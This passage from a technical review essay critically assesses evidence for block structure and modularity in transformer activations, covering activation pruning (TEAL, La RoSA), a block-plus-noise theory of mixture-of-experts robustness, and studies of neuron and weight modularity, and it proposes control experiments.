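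Their method also keeps a fixed number of entries for every token, whereas TEAL applies a fixed threshold. Both methods can tune how much to prune at different points in a layer, but TEAL's greedy search treats each layer separately, while La RoSA uses a grid search and applies the same settings to every layer. Liu, Xu and colleagues made their changes one at a time in Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity:

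| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.47 |
| TEAL | 6.80 |
| Fixed number of entries per token | 6.25 |
| Also tuned sparsity levels | 6.02 |
| Also rotation | 5.87 |

Most of the improvement over TEAL came from the first two changes. The rotation helped more in Llama-3-8B, where it lowered perplexity from 7.71 to 7.22. One rotation shared by all layers was slightly worse than the original axes in both models.

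Keeping the same number of entries for every token also matters for the heatmaps, because it would avoid nearly empty rows. By the earlier calculation, TEAL should produce such rows for tokens with massive activations. This fits Liu, Xu and colleagues' finding that tokens at the start of a text need far lower thresholds than TEAL's to reach the same sparsity, at least in the attention block they plotted.

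The gain from rotation shows that the original axes are not the best ones for pruning, but it is little evidence about whether they have meaning. Pruning removes the least when a few coordinates hold most of the variation, and principal component analysis is designed to produce such coordinates. In the earlier example of a table, half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have one of 2. Zeroing the smallest 67% of values removes about 7% of the total squared size. After a random rotation, which makes all the spreads roughly equal, the same sparsity removes about 19%. This difference can arise without latent features or blocks.

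The gain doesn't rule out blocks either. If each group of tokens used only its own coordinates, each principal component would use coordinates from only one block, so the rotation would leave the blocks in place. Adding equally strong, independent noise to every cell wouldn't change this in a long enough text, although components of similar strength could mix. Researchers could therefore test for blocks plus noise in Llama by checking whether each principal component is concentrated in one of the 20 groups of coordinates, as it should be if that description is right.

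## Is what pruning removes really noise?

Much of what pruning removes probably isn't noise, at least at the sparsity levels where Sun, Nittala and Burkholz see the clearest blocks. "Noise" here has to mean variation the model could do without, rather than randomness, because Llama computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from rounding. The obvious check is to remove the small activations and measure how much worse the model gets.

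### What pruning costs

Liu and colleagues pruned the inputs to all seven weight matrices in every layer and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | No pruning | 40% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.07 | 5.22 | 5.43 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.87 | 6.21 | 6.67 | 9.06 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 4.28 |

A perplexity of 5.87 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%. In Llama-3-8B this probability falls to 16% at 40% sparsity and to 11% at 65%.

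The effect on accuracy also depends on the task. At 40% sparsity, Llama-3-8B's score fell only from 80.8% to 80.5% on questions about everyday physics, but from 49.8% to 43.8% on school mathematics problems. At 65% sparsity, its mathematics score was 17.5%. So some of the values removed at 40% sparsity seem to matter for arithmetic.

The clearest heatmaps use 70% sparsity, which is beyond the range of the table. In a separate test at 70%, Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 13.39 for Llama-3-8B, more than twice the original. *ActTail* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that perplexity rose from 5.11 to 9.35 at 70% for Llama-2-7B, the model in the main heatmap, using a variant of TEAL that keeps a fixed number of entries per token. These figures come from pruning the whole model. Zeroing only the entries in one heatmap would surely raise perplexity less, but Sun and colleagues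 don't report how much less.

When Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, they pruned activations only in the second half of each prompt. Pruning everything except the sensitive first few tokens raised it by about the same amount. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, pruned activations at every token. Perplexity in Llama-3-8B rose by 24% at 50% sparsity and by 72% at 60%, compared with 14% and 33% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two groups' perplexities without pruning also differ (6.75 and 5.87), so the first tokens may not account for the whole gap.

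### Why a low cost doesn't mean noise

Pruning to 40% sparsity raises perplexity only slightly, but as the calculations for bell-shaped data showed, removing small values can do little harm simply because they are small. Redundancy can have the same effect. If two coordinates carry the same information, a model can lose either one without much harm, though neither is noise. This may be why larger models tolerate more pruning, a trend that Szatkowski and colleagues found in the feed-forward layers of several model families. In Liu and colleagues' tests at 65% sparsity, average accuracy fell by 8.3 points in Llama-2-7B but only by 3.4 points in Llama-2-70B. The larger model could have more noise or more redundancy, and we can't tell which from how much pruning hurts performance.

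Pruning could also cut into latent features themselves. A feature that spreads over many coordinates may contribute only a little to each.

Another difficulty is that TEAL's greedy search usually prunes the input to the up matrix less than the input to the gate matrix, even though both read the same vector. *Prox* (2026) reports the same tendency in Qwen3-8B and takes it to mean that the up matrix's computation matters more for the layer's output. TEAL can therefore zero a coordinate for the gate matrix but keep it for the up matrix. If the value were noise in the activations, it would be noise for both. The search measures how much each matrix's output depends on the value, which is partly determined by the weights. *WINA* (2025) accounts for this by using both the size of each activation and the size of the weight column it multiplies in its pruning rule.

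*R-Sparse* (2025) tested the removed part more directly by replacing small hidden activations with one of a few fixed values instead of zero. With just two such values, performance recovered even when 90% of the activations were replaced. The exact sizes of these activations apparently matter little, which supports the noise reading, but their general level does matter. The full R-Sparse method also uses the small values. It multiplies them by a compressed copy of the weight matrix and adds the result to the output, as *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) describes.

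Xu and colleagues kept the zeros but added a learned vector to the layer, the same for every token. In Llama-3-8B this undid about a third of the rise in perplexity at 50% sparsity (perplexity fell from 8.34 to 7.83) and about two fifths at 60% (from 11.62 to 9.63). It worked nearly as well when they learned the vectors from web text instead of Wikipedia. A fixed vector can't restore information about particular tokens, so this part of the damage must have been a systematic shift. Zeroing noise with an average of zero would not shift a matrix's average output. However, neither experiment isolates the input activations, and the evidence from R-Sparse is about hidden activations.

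### The block-plus-noise model

In Sun and colleagues' theory, each token in the clean block table *X* has a target *y*, a weighted sum of its clean coordinates. The predictor has to estimate *y* from the noisy table *X + E*, where each entry of *E* is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ².

The comparison uses two linear predictors. The dense predictor applies one set of coefficients to every token. The routed predictor, which stands for a mixture of experts, has a separate set for each block. A router sends each token to the expert for its block, and that expert uses only the block's coordinates.

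The main theorem compares the best possible version of each, as if there were unlimited data and the router never made a mistake. Suppose that a block has a single coordinate with signal variance λ and true coefficient β, and that a share *p* of the tokens belongs to it. Its mean squared error is

routed: σ²λβ² / (λ + σ²)

dense: σ²λβ² / (pλ + σ²)

The overall error is the average over blocks, weighted by *p*. For larger blocks, a covariance matrix replaces λ. The formulas differ only in *p*, and because *p* is at most 1, the dense predictor can never do better than the routed one.

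This happens because each coordinate carries signal on only some tokens but noise on all of them. Take 20 equally common blocks of one coordinate each, with a signal variance of 8, a noise variance of 1 and true coefficients of 1. If an expert uses the coefficient *b*, its error is

8(1 − b)² + b²

The first term is the signal it misses and the second is the noise it lets in. The best choice is b = 8/9, which gives an error of 0.89. The dense predictor lets in noise from all 20 coordinates on every token, so its error is

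8(1 − b)² + 20b²

The best choice is now b = 2/7, and the error is 5.71. Always predicting zero would give an error of 8, so the dense predictor gains little from a fairly strong signal. Extra noise after training also raises its error more than the routed predictor's. If the noise variance rises to 4, the routed error becomes 3.3 and the dense error 10.6, provided the router is still always right.

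That proviso matters a great deal here because a real router would have to find the block from the same noisy coordinates. Its best strategy would be to pick the coordinate with the largest absolute value, which is right only about 48% of the time. Its error would then be about 3.7, which is better than 5.71 but much worse than 0.89.

Sun and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds a router's excess risk, meaning how much worse it is than the best possible router. They take this to show that nearly perfect routing is feasible, but a router could meet the bound and still be wrong half the time. This problem shrinks quickly as blocks get larger. With about 205 coordinates per block, as in the Llama heatmaps, routing would be almost perfect even if the signal were no stronger than the noise. Perfect routing is therefore a reasonable assumption if Llama has blocks of that kind.

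When a router does fail, specialised experts can do worse than a dense predictor, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a disturbance adds a false signal, twice the normal size, to another block, and the router selects that block instead of the correct one. In the example with 20 blocks, the routed error is then about 34 and the dense error 8.3.

The dense predictor also approximates a real feed-forward layer poorly, because it has to treat every token alike. Llama's gates let a layer use a coordinate for some tokens and not for others, which is a kind of routing. In one test, Sun and colleagues compared routed and dense two-layer ReLU networks on artificial data with perfect blocks. Although they gave the routed network the correct block for every input, it beat the dense network by only 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points in four runs.

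### Pruning should help if the theory describes Llama

If activations consist of blocks plus noise, and the cells outside the blocks contain only noise, zeroing the small values should improve a dense predictor even without retraining. Sun and colleagues don't discuss this prediction. In the example with 20 blocks, the dense error falls from 5.71 to about 5.4 at 70% sparsity and to about 4.9 at 90%, because most of the removed values are noise and the small signal values removed with them hardly matter.

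In the six real models that Liu and colleagues tested, however, pruning did not lower perplexity at any level. At 90% sparsity, Llama-3-8B's perplexity was about 414,000, which is worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary. Brief fine-tuning at 70% sparsity lowered perplexity from 13.39 to 9.93, still far above the original 5.87.

The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the theory, which describes one table and one linear prediction. Liu and colleagues pruned every layer, so errors could build up, and they also pruned the attention blocks. Zeroing small values in the feed-forward inputs alone might do less harm. But the results give no sign that pruning cleans up the activations in a way that helps the model.

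The small size of the blocks is another problem for the theory. They cover only about 5% of the table, but 30% of the entries survive at 70% sparsity, so at least five sixths of the survivors must lie outside the blocks. According to the theory, those survivors are noise too, so removing the smallest entries could make the blocks stand out somewhat, but most of what remained would still be noise.

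A direct test would zero every value outside each token's own block, large or small, in one layer at a time. This removes 95% of the entries. If they were noise, the model should work about as well as before, or better. A gentler test would leave the large values alone and swap the small ones between tokens, within the same coordinate. Swapping noise for similar noise should make no difference on average, so any rise in perplexity would mean that the small values carry information about their own tokens. Sun and colleagues report neither test.

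### Are routed models more robust to noise?

Sun and colleagues instead support the theory with experiments on whether routed models are more robust to noise. The most detailed experiments use probes on T5-small activations. They divided the activation coordinates into groups and trained a simple classifier, called an expert, on each group. They then recorded which expert did best on each training example and trained a router to predict this. For comparison, they trained a dense probe, a single linear classifier on all the coordinates. They trained all the probes on clean activations and tested them on activations with added Gaussian noise.

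The table shows how many percentage points the probes lost at the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 2), according to the paper's appendix. Scores are accuracies, except for grammaticality, which is scored by F1. The ranges cover four routed probes, which used 1 of 4, 2 of 4, 4 of 6 or 6 of 8 experts for each input.

| Task | Dense probe | Routed probes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 16.9 | 9.5 to 14.0 |
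| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8.5 | 3.1 to 7.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 25.6 | 18.0 to 21.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 31.7 | 25.8 to 26.9 |

In the appendix, the routed probes lost less on all four tasks. But in the conference version's main text, the routed probe lost 7.75 points on AG News at the same noise level, while the probes it was compared with lost 3.92 to 5.98. The two tables differ on which kind of probe is more robust and on how much damage the noise does. Both tables had the appendix's numbers in the January 2026 preprint, so the main table must have changed later, perhaps along with the setup. The AG News results can't support either side until someone reconciles the two tables.

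The results were mixed when the text contained realistic errors. After one swap of neighbouring words, the dense probe lost 18.6 points on grammaticality, while the routed probes lost 7.0 to 12.6. But after one typing error on MNLI, three of the four routed probes lost slightly more than the dense one.

The comparison has several weaknesses even where the routed probes did better:

- **Labels helped to define the groups.** The Fisher scores depend on the class labels, so good results don't show that the activations fall into such groups on their own.
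- **The penalties differed.** The dense probe used Lasso, which tends to rely on a few coordinates, while the experts used a penalty that spreads weight over many. If two coordinates carry the same signal, averaging them halves the variance of the noise, but relying on one of them doesn't. The experts could be more robust for this reason alone.
- **Tuning may have favoured the routed probes.** Sun and colleagues report the best result from a search over penalty strengths for the routed probes, and mention no such search for the dense one.
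- **A smaller loss isn't a higher score.** A classifier that ignores its input loses nothing when noise arrives.

The pattern among the routed probes doesn't fit the noise-filter explanation well either. In their lay summary, Sun and colleagues describe a mixture of experts as "completely ignoring" irrelevant noise. If so, a probe that uses one of four experts should filter best, because it ignores about three quarters of the coordinates. But the probe that used six of eight lost the least on all four tasks. On MNLI, the loss was 21.2 points with 1 of 4 experts, 21.1 with 2 of 4, 19.0 with 4 of 6 and 18.0 with 6 of 8, so the probes became more robust as they ignored less. Combining several classifiers, which averages out some of their errors, could explain this better than filtering.

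Sun and colleagues came closer to testing an ordinary language model. They divided the feed-forward layers of T5-base, a larger relative of T5-small, into 96 experts and used only some of them for each input. When film reviews contained word swaps or typing errors, the version with 40 active experts was more accurate on average, over 100 random seeds, than the full model. This is the best evidence that leaving out part of a dense model can help against noise, but it comes from a single task and doesn't show that the experts match blocks in the input activations.

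Sun and colleagues compared V-MoE, a vision transformer with expert layers, with an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) on corrupted images. V-MoE held up better, but it received images 384 pixels wide while ViT received images 224 pixels wide, and the models also differed in size. Size alone could matter, because larger networks are typically more robust, according to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, and experts add parameters while keeping computation roughly constant. The robustness may also not come from routing. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with expert layers to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and some single experts were more robust than the full model with its router.

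### Does robustness point to blocks?

The theorem shows that routing helps if the data consist of blocks and noise, but it leaves open whether routing can help without blocks. One of Sun and colleagues' experiments suggests that it can. They varied how much the blocks in artificial data overlapped, and gave the routed model the correct expert for every input. The gap in accuracy between the routed and dense models was 0.097 with no overlap and 0.091 with full overlap.

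This result is encouraging for using a mixture of experts on untidy data, but it weakens the noise-filter explanation. With full overlap, no group has coordinates of its own, so an expert has no irrelevant coordinates to filter out. Nearly all of the advantage must then come from something else, most likely the correct routing, which gives the model information about the type of input that the dense model never receives.

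A routed model's robustness is therefore weak evidence for blocks even in its own training data. It is even weaker evidence for blocks in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have no router and whose training never required their coordinates to form groups.

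## What do better-controlled studies of modules find?

Studies with proper baselines have found modules among the hidden neurons of some transformers and in the weights of many other networks. The modules are often only moderately clearer than in the baselines, and a network can have modules without using different parts for different functions. None of these studies looked for groups of tokens and coordinates in input activations, but they help to judge how plausible such groups are, and several of their controls would also work for the Llama heatmaps.

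### Most ReLU neurons are inactive on most tokens

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one entry in the layer's hidden vector, together with its input and output weights. In older transformers with ReLU, a neuron is active on a token if its activation is above zero. About half of the neurons are active before training, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often.

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured how much training changes the share of hidden activations that are non-zero. By the end of training, only 2.7% were non-zero on average in T5-Base, or about 83 of the 3,072 in a layer. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%, and larger models had lower percentages.

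Different tokens use different neurons, as they would have to if the hidden activations formed blocks. Li and colleagues ran about 410,000 tokens through a trained T5 model and found that every neuron in the first layer was active at least occasionally, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of the tokens. The low average therefore did not come from a few neurons that were always active and others that never were.

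However, this sparsity doesn't require meaningful data. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on randomly assigned labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also appeared when they replaced the images with random pixels. So sparse hidden activations alone are weak evidence that a network has learned features of the world.

The cause probably lies in the training process. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, link sparsity to the tendency of training to settle where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They derive an equation of roughly this form:

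share of active neurons = flatness measure / (squared size of the layer's inputs × squared gradient at its hidden activations)

The flatness measure is lower where the loss is flatter. In the experiments, the denominator grew faster than the numerator, so fewer neurons stayed active. Earlier explanations covered only special cases, such as two-layer networks or the first step of training. The new equation applies to deep networks, but it mainly specifies which quantities must change together, and why they change as they do is still partly unexplained.

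### Grouping neurons into experts

If only a few neurons are active at a time, a model can save computation by grouping its neurons and computing only the groups each token needs. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2021) did this with trained T5 models without changing any weights. It measured how strongly each pair of neurons was active together, then used a graph-partitioning algorithm to divide each layer into groups of 32 neurons that tended to be active together. A small router predicted which groups would be most active. The models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward weights.

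Zhang, Lin and colleagues took this as confirmation that transformers learn functional partitions. But they also tried random groups, and the comparison makes their conclusion less certain. The table shows T5-Large's accuracy using 20% of its neurons. "Ideal choice" means they computed every hidden activation first and then kept the groups with the largest totals.

| Groups | How groups are chosen | Film reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Reading (RACE) |
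|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ideal choice | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation | Ideal choice | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

When the groups to use are chosen ideally, random groups lower performance by at most 2.2 points. Sparsity alone can explain much of this result. If 3% of neurons are active and they are randomly distributed among groups of 32, the fifth of groups with the most active neurons contains about half of all active neurons and probably more than half of the total activation. A layer can therefore perform well with a fifth of its neurons even if it contains no modules.

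The rows with a trained router are better evidence for modules. In those rows, random groups lost up to 6.3 points, while co-activation groups lost at most 2.3. The router receives only the layer's input, so co-activation groups must be easier to predict from that input, perhaps because their neurons respond to something in common.

The groups also don't divide the inputs as neatly as blocks would. In T5-Small, some experts were used for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Inputs that shared a rarely used expert were clearly similar, while inputs that shared a heavily used one were hardly more alike than inputs in general. In a table of hidden activations, this would look like a few full columns next to some small blocks.

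### Do the experts have functions?

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) is the most thorough test of whether such groups have functions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues studied T5, using MoEfication only to assign its neurons to groups, and Switch Transformer, a similar model with experts built in before training. Both had 16 experts per layer.

They collected 576 yes-or-no problems of three kinds. Most of them (529) were about telling apart two senses of a word. Another 39 were about recognising correct factual statements, and 8 were language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. To score a neuron on a problem, they took its highest activation in each text, ranked the texts by this value, and computed the average precision:

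average over all "yes" texts of (number of "yes" texts ranked at or above this one) / (number of all texts ranked at or above it)

A neuron that ranks every "yes" text above every "no" text scores 1. One unrelated to the problem scores about 0.5 if half of the texts are "yes" texts.

The best neurons in trained models scored much higher than the best in untrained ones. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues then looked at the top 1% of neurons for each problem. Problems of the same kind shared more top neurons than problems of different kinds. In untrained models the overlap was about 1%, the level expected by chance. The specialisation was only partial, though, because many neurons that were good at facts were also good at language tasks.

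The study then tested whether the top neurons cluster in particular experts. It counted an expert as functional for one kind of problem if the expert held more of the top neurons than expected from independent random placement (p < 0.001). The table gives the share of experts that met this criterion.

| Model | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5 | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
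| Trained T5 | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5 | MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Trained Switch Transformer | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained Switch Transformer | Built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of T5's random groups passed the test for word senses, so a tiny p-value means little here. The test treats the problems as independent, but some neurons rank near the top on many of them. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, an expert should hold about 1,016 top places by chance across the 529 word-sense problems, and about 95 more are enough to pass. One neuron with 100 top places could make up that difference. On the eight language tasks, where no neuron can hold more than eight top places, random groups almost never passed.

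The comparison with random groups avoids this problem, and the real experts do better in every column. Their advantage is modest for word senses but large for language tasks. Part of T5's advantage may come from the grouping method, because MoEfication groups neurons that behave alike, and such neurons will tend to score alike too. Switch Transformer's experts were defined before training, so this objection doesn't apply to it, and its advantage is at least as large.

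To test whether the model uses these experts, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, this time using 96 experts per layer, added random noise to the hidden activations of the T5 experts that scored highest on four language tasks. Disturbing 10% of the experts in the last four layers, or about 3% of all experts in the model, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Once the share exceeded 6%, disturbing experts did more damage than disturbing an equal number of the best individual neurons. The researchers concluded that the neurons in an expert work together.

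The same noise also badly hurt performance on five tasks that weren't used to choose the experts, so these experts seem to matter for language tasks in general. The T5 experiment didn't test for a double dissociation, and it compared the chosen experts with random neurons but not with randomly chosen experts.

The test on Switch Transformer was more specific but gave a smaller effect. The researchers restricted the last four layers either to the functional experts for a task or to an equal number of other experts, and then finetuned the model. Average scores on seven tasks were 74.45 with the functional experts, 72.78 with the others and 73.23 with no restriction. Leaving out the functional experts lowered the average by less than half a point compared with no restriction, perhaps because finetuning let the remaining experts take over their functions.

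The experts also seem to form early. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained both models from scratch and compared the rankings of experts on a problem between consecutive saved versions of each model. The rank correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for single neurons. Averages over many neurons are steadier than single values, but the rankings of random groups of the same size settled more slowly than those of the real experts, so averaging can't explain the whole difference.

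### From hidden neurons to input coordinates

This is fairly good evidence for modules among the hidden neurons of two ReLU models. It doesn't imply that the input activations have blocks, because different neurons can use different linear combinations of the same coordinates. For example, one neuron could apply ReLU to the sum of two input coordinates, and another could apply it to the first minus the second.

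| Token | Input 1 | Input 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

The hidden activations form two perfect blocks, but the absolute values of the inputs are all the same. A real layer has thousands of neurons and thousands of input coordinates, so there are even more ways for it to contain modules that cannot be detected from single input coordinates.

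Llama also doesn't use ReLU. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had to replace BERT's smoother activation function with ReLU and train the model further before they could apply their method. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues list their study's restriction to ReLU models as a limitation.

The closest evidence on gated models comes from Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*. They studied four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has gated feed-forward layers with SiLU like Llama's. Their question was how many earlier parts of the network determine whether a neuron becomes active. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier neurons and attention outputs, so one can score each contribution separately:

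relevance = (w · u)² × Var(c)

Here *w* is the neuron's vector of input weights, *u* is the direction that the earlier part writes to the stream, and *c* is how strongly it writes on a given token, after normalisation. A part matters if it writes in a direction the neuron reads, with a strength that varies between tokens.

For every neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept the most relevant contributions and replaced the rest with their averages. With 5% of the contributions kept, this approximation still distinguished active from inactive tokens with an AUC above 0.9 in most layers. With a random 25% kept, the AUC fell to between 0.7 and 0.86 in the middle layers. Redundancy therefore can't be the whole explanation, because it matters which contributions are kept.

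Results were weaker in the gated model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when the researchers replaced contributions in all layers at once. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, choosing contributions separately for each neuron lost its advantage over a single list for all neurons between 10% and 5%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this already happened between 25% and 15%. This test disrupts a gated model more because it disturbs the inputs to both the gate and the up branch.

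Sparse dependencies don't imply modules, because each neuron could depend on its own small set of earlier parts, and neurons might not tend to share the same set. The dependencies also don't have to be sparse in coordinates, since a single earlier neuron can write to every coordinate of the residual stream.

Knittel and Pfister also found that most neurons in the first layer behaved almost normally even with only 1% of the contributions, because the token embedding, which the researchers always kept, largely determined their values. (GPT-2 also adds an embedding for the token's position.) If the token embedding is as dominant in Llama, its layer-0 inputs mostly reflect which token is present. This makes it more likely that the clearest blocks in the Llama heatmaps are groups of recurring words.

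### Modules in the weights

Researchers can also look for modules in a network's weights, without running any data through it. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links between them. They divide the network into 12 groups by spectral clustering, the method behind the Llama heatmaps, and compute the normalised cut:

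n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of links leaving the group) / (total link strength of the group's neurons)

A low value means most links stay within groups. Dividing the value by the number of groups gives the average share of link strength that leaves a group.

Clustering finds some structure even in random weights. In a layered network with random weights, splitting the neurons at random into 12 equal groups would give an n-cut of about 11, because about eleven twelfths of each group's link strength would go to other groups. Filan and colleagues clustered untrained networks and measured 10.2 to 10.4. They therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros but removes any arrangement into groups.

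Only some of the trained networks passed this test. Small fully connected networks did best when Filan and colleagues trained them with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Medium-sized image classifiers were usually no more modular than their shuffled copies, unless they were trained with both dropout and weight pruning. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

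The differences can be highly statistically significant but small. The same team's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which they have since replaced with two later papers, divided each network's neurons into four groups after pruning 90% of the weights. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, an average of 47% of a group's connection strength went to neurons outside the group, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures were 43% and 50%. On a harder set of photographs, without dropout, five of ten networks were less modular than all of their shuffled copies.

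That paper also tested whether modules come from learning. All ten networks that memorised random labels for random images were more modular than their shuffled copies, to about the same degree as the networks trained on clothing images. Networks that failed to learn the random labels were no more modular than their shuffled copies. Learning seems to produce modules even when there is nothing meaningful to learn, so modules in the weights are not evidence of meaningful latent features.

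Another experiment suggests that a task's structure can also affect how modular a network is. Filan and colleagues placed two small images side by side. In one version, both images showed the same class, so either was enough to give the answer. In the other, the answer depended on the sum of two unrelated classes, so the network had to process both images. Networks trained on the sums were more modular than their shuffled copies, as one would expect if separate neurons handled each image.

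### Testing what the groups do

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a controlled version of the Llama analysis. The study used spectral clustering to group neurons in image classifiers, linking them by either their weights or the correlations between their activations. It used squared rank correlations, so neurons with opposite responses counted as similar.

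They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They switched each group off and measured the loss of accuracy. They also measured how consistently the group's neurons responded to the same features of an image. The groups were unusually important more often than random groups were, but in some settings they were not more important on average. Their neurons responded more consistently to visual features, but not to the class labels. The main findings held when the researchers used 8 or 12 groups instead of 16.

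Random groups of coordinates would be an easy control to add for Llama. One could zero the coordinates in one of the 20 groups, measure how much worse the model predicts the tokens assigned to that group, and repeat this with random groups of the same size. If the blocks reflect features that the model uses, zeroing the real group should worsen predictions for its own tokens more than for other tokens. The random groups should match the real one in average activation size, because otherwise a group with an outlier channel would seem important for that reason alone.

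### Pruning can sharpen modules without simplifying decisions

The Llama blocks became clearer with more activation pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Siyu Zhang, 2026) tested a related effect of weight pruning in DeiT-III, an image-classification transformer. The pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it receives and removes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang then finetuned the pruned models for two passes through the training data to recover accuracy.

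The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real weights. It was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights with Wanda and 1.03 after pruning 90%. These values are sums over 12 groups, so the average share of link strength leaving a group was about 2, 5 and 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies.

Most of the increase came from the positions of the removed weights. In a second shuffle, Siyu Zhang moved only the surviving weights among the surviving positions. Against these copies, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54, and it was almost the same at every sparsity from 10% to 70%. It then rose to 0.36 at 80% and 0.48 at 90%.

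A calculation shows how pruning can have this effect. Suppose a layer has 12 equal groups, and weights within groups are typically twice as large as weights between them. About 15% of the link strength then lies within groups. If the weights follow bell curves, removing the smallest 70% raises this share to about 22%, because a larger fraction of the weights between groups falls below the threshold. Pruning makes the groups look clearer only by exaggerating a difference that was already there. Activation pruning can similarly exaggerate differences in scale between coordinates.

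Siyu Zhang also tested whether clearer modules in the weights made the model's decisions simpler. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang looked for a small set of nodes (neurons, coordinates and parts of attention heads) that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other node is held at its average. Such a set is called a class circuit. Smaller circuits that overlap less would mean simpler decisions.

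Pruning did not reduce the circuits' share of all nodes, which was 15.0% in the original model and 15.8% in each of the two finetuned Wanda models. It also did not make different classes' circuits more separate. The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Their share of the surviving weights was slightly larger than before.

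Siyu Zhang took several precautions when comparing circuit sizes. A circuit can be smaller simply because it reproduces the model less well, so Zhang trimmed every model's circuits until they matched that model's decisions with the same accuracy. Zhang also limited how much normalisation amplifies the remaining nodes when others are missing. Without this limit, the original model's circuits lost much more accuracy than the 90% model's, which could make the pruned circuits look smaller.

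Finetuning changes a model even without pruning, so Siyu Zhang also finetuned the original model in the same way. This control didn't change the modularity gap, but it did change how to interpret the single-neuron results. A score for how well neurons in the last block separate the classes fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 in the 70% Wanda model. Finetuning alone lowered it further, to 0.773, so the drop can't be attributed to pruning. Circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points with finetuning alone and by another 0.58 with pruning to 70%, which confirms that pruning affects them.

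The result would mean little if the circuits didn't contain what the model relies on. To check this, Siyu Zhang pruned the model to 70% without finetuning, then restored some of the removed weights. Pruning lowered accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the probability the model gave to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other circuits, from random nodes, or with similar Wanda scores reversed at most 42%.

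A similar restoration test could show whether Llama's blocks matter. A researcher would zero the small activations as TEAL does, then restore only those inside each token's block and measure how much perplexity recovers. The control would restore the same number of similarly sized values from outside the block. If the blocks hold the information the model uses and the rest is noise, restoring values inside the block should lower perplexity much more than the control does.

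### Structural and functional modularity

Siyu Zhang's results distinguish two properties that are often both called "modular". Structural modularity is how cleanly the weights divide into groups, and functional modularity is whether different functions rely on different parts of the network. Pruning increased structural modularity but left functional modularity unchanged, at least as measured by class circuits. Béna and Goodman also found that the two can differ in small networks with built-in modules. Siyu Zhang also cites a 2025 study by Golechha and colleagues, who trained image networks to have modular weights. This made the class circuits smaller but did not make the groups more specialised for particular classes.

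Blocks in a table of activations don't establish either kind of modularity, but the weights could provide an independent check on the Llama blocks. Zhang's graphs include the 768 coordinates that enter each feed-forward layer, along with its hidden neurons and outputs, so the method groups input coordinates without using activations. One could apply it to Llama's gate, up and down matrices and compare the results with the 20 groups from the heatmaps. Because the two methods use different data, agreement beyond chance would be good evidence that the groups matter to the layer. The original DeiT-III model's modularity gap was 0.45 in each of the first three transformer blocks and 0.12 in the last. Llama's heatmaps are also clearest in early layers, but the models differ too much for this to be more than a hint.

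### Training with sparse weights

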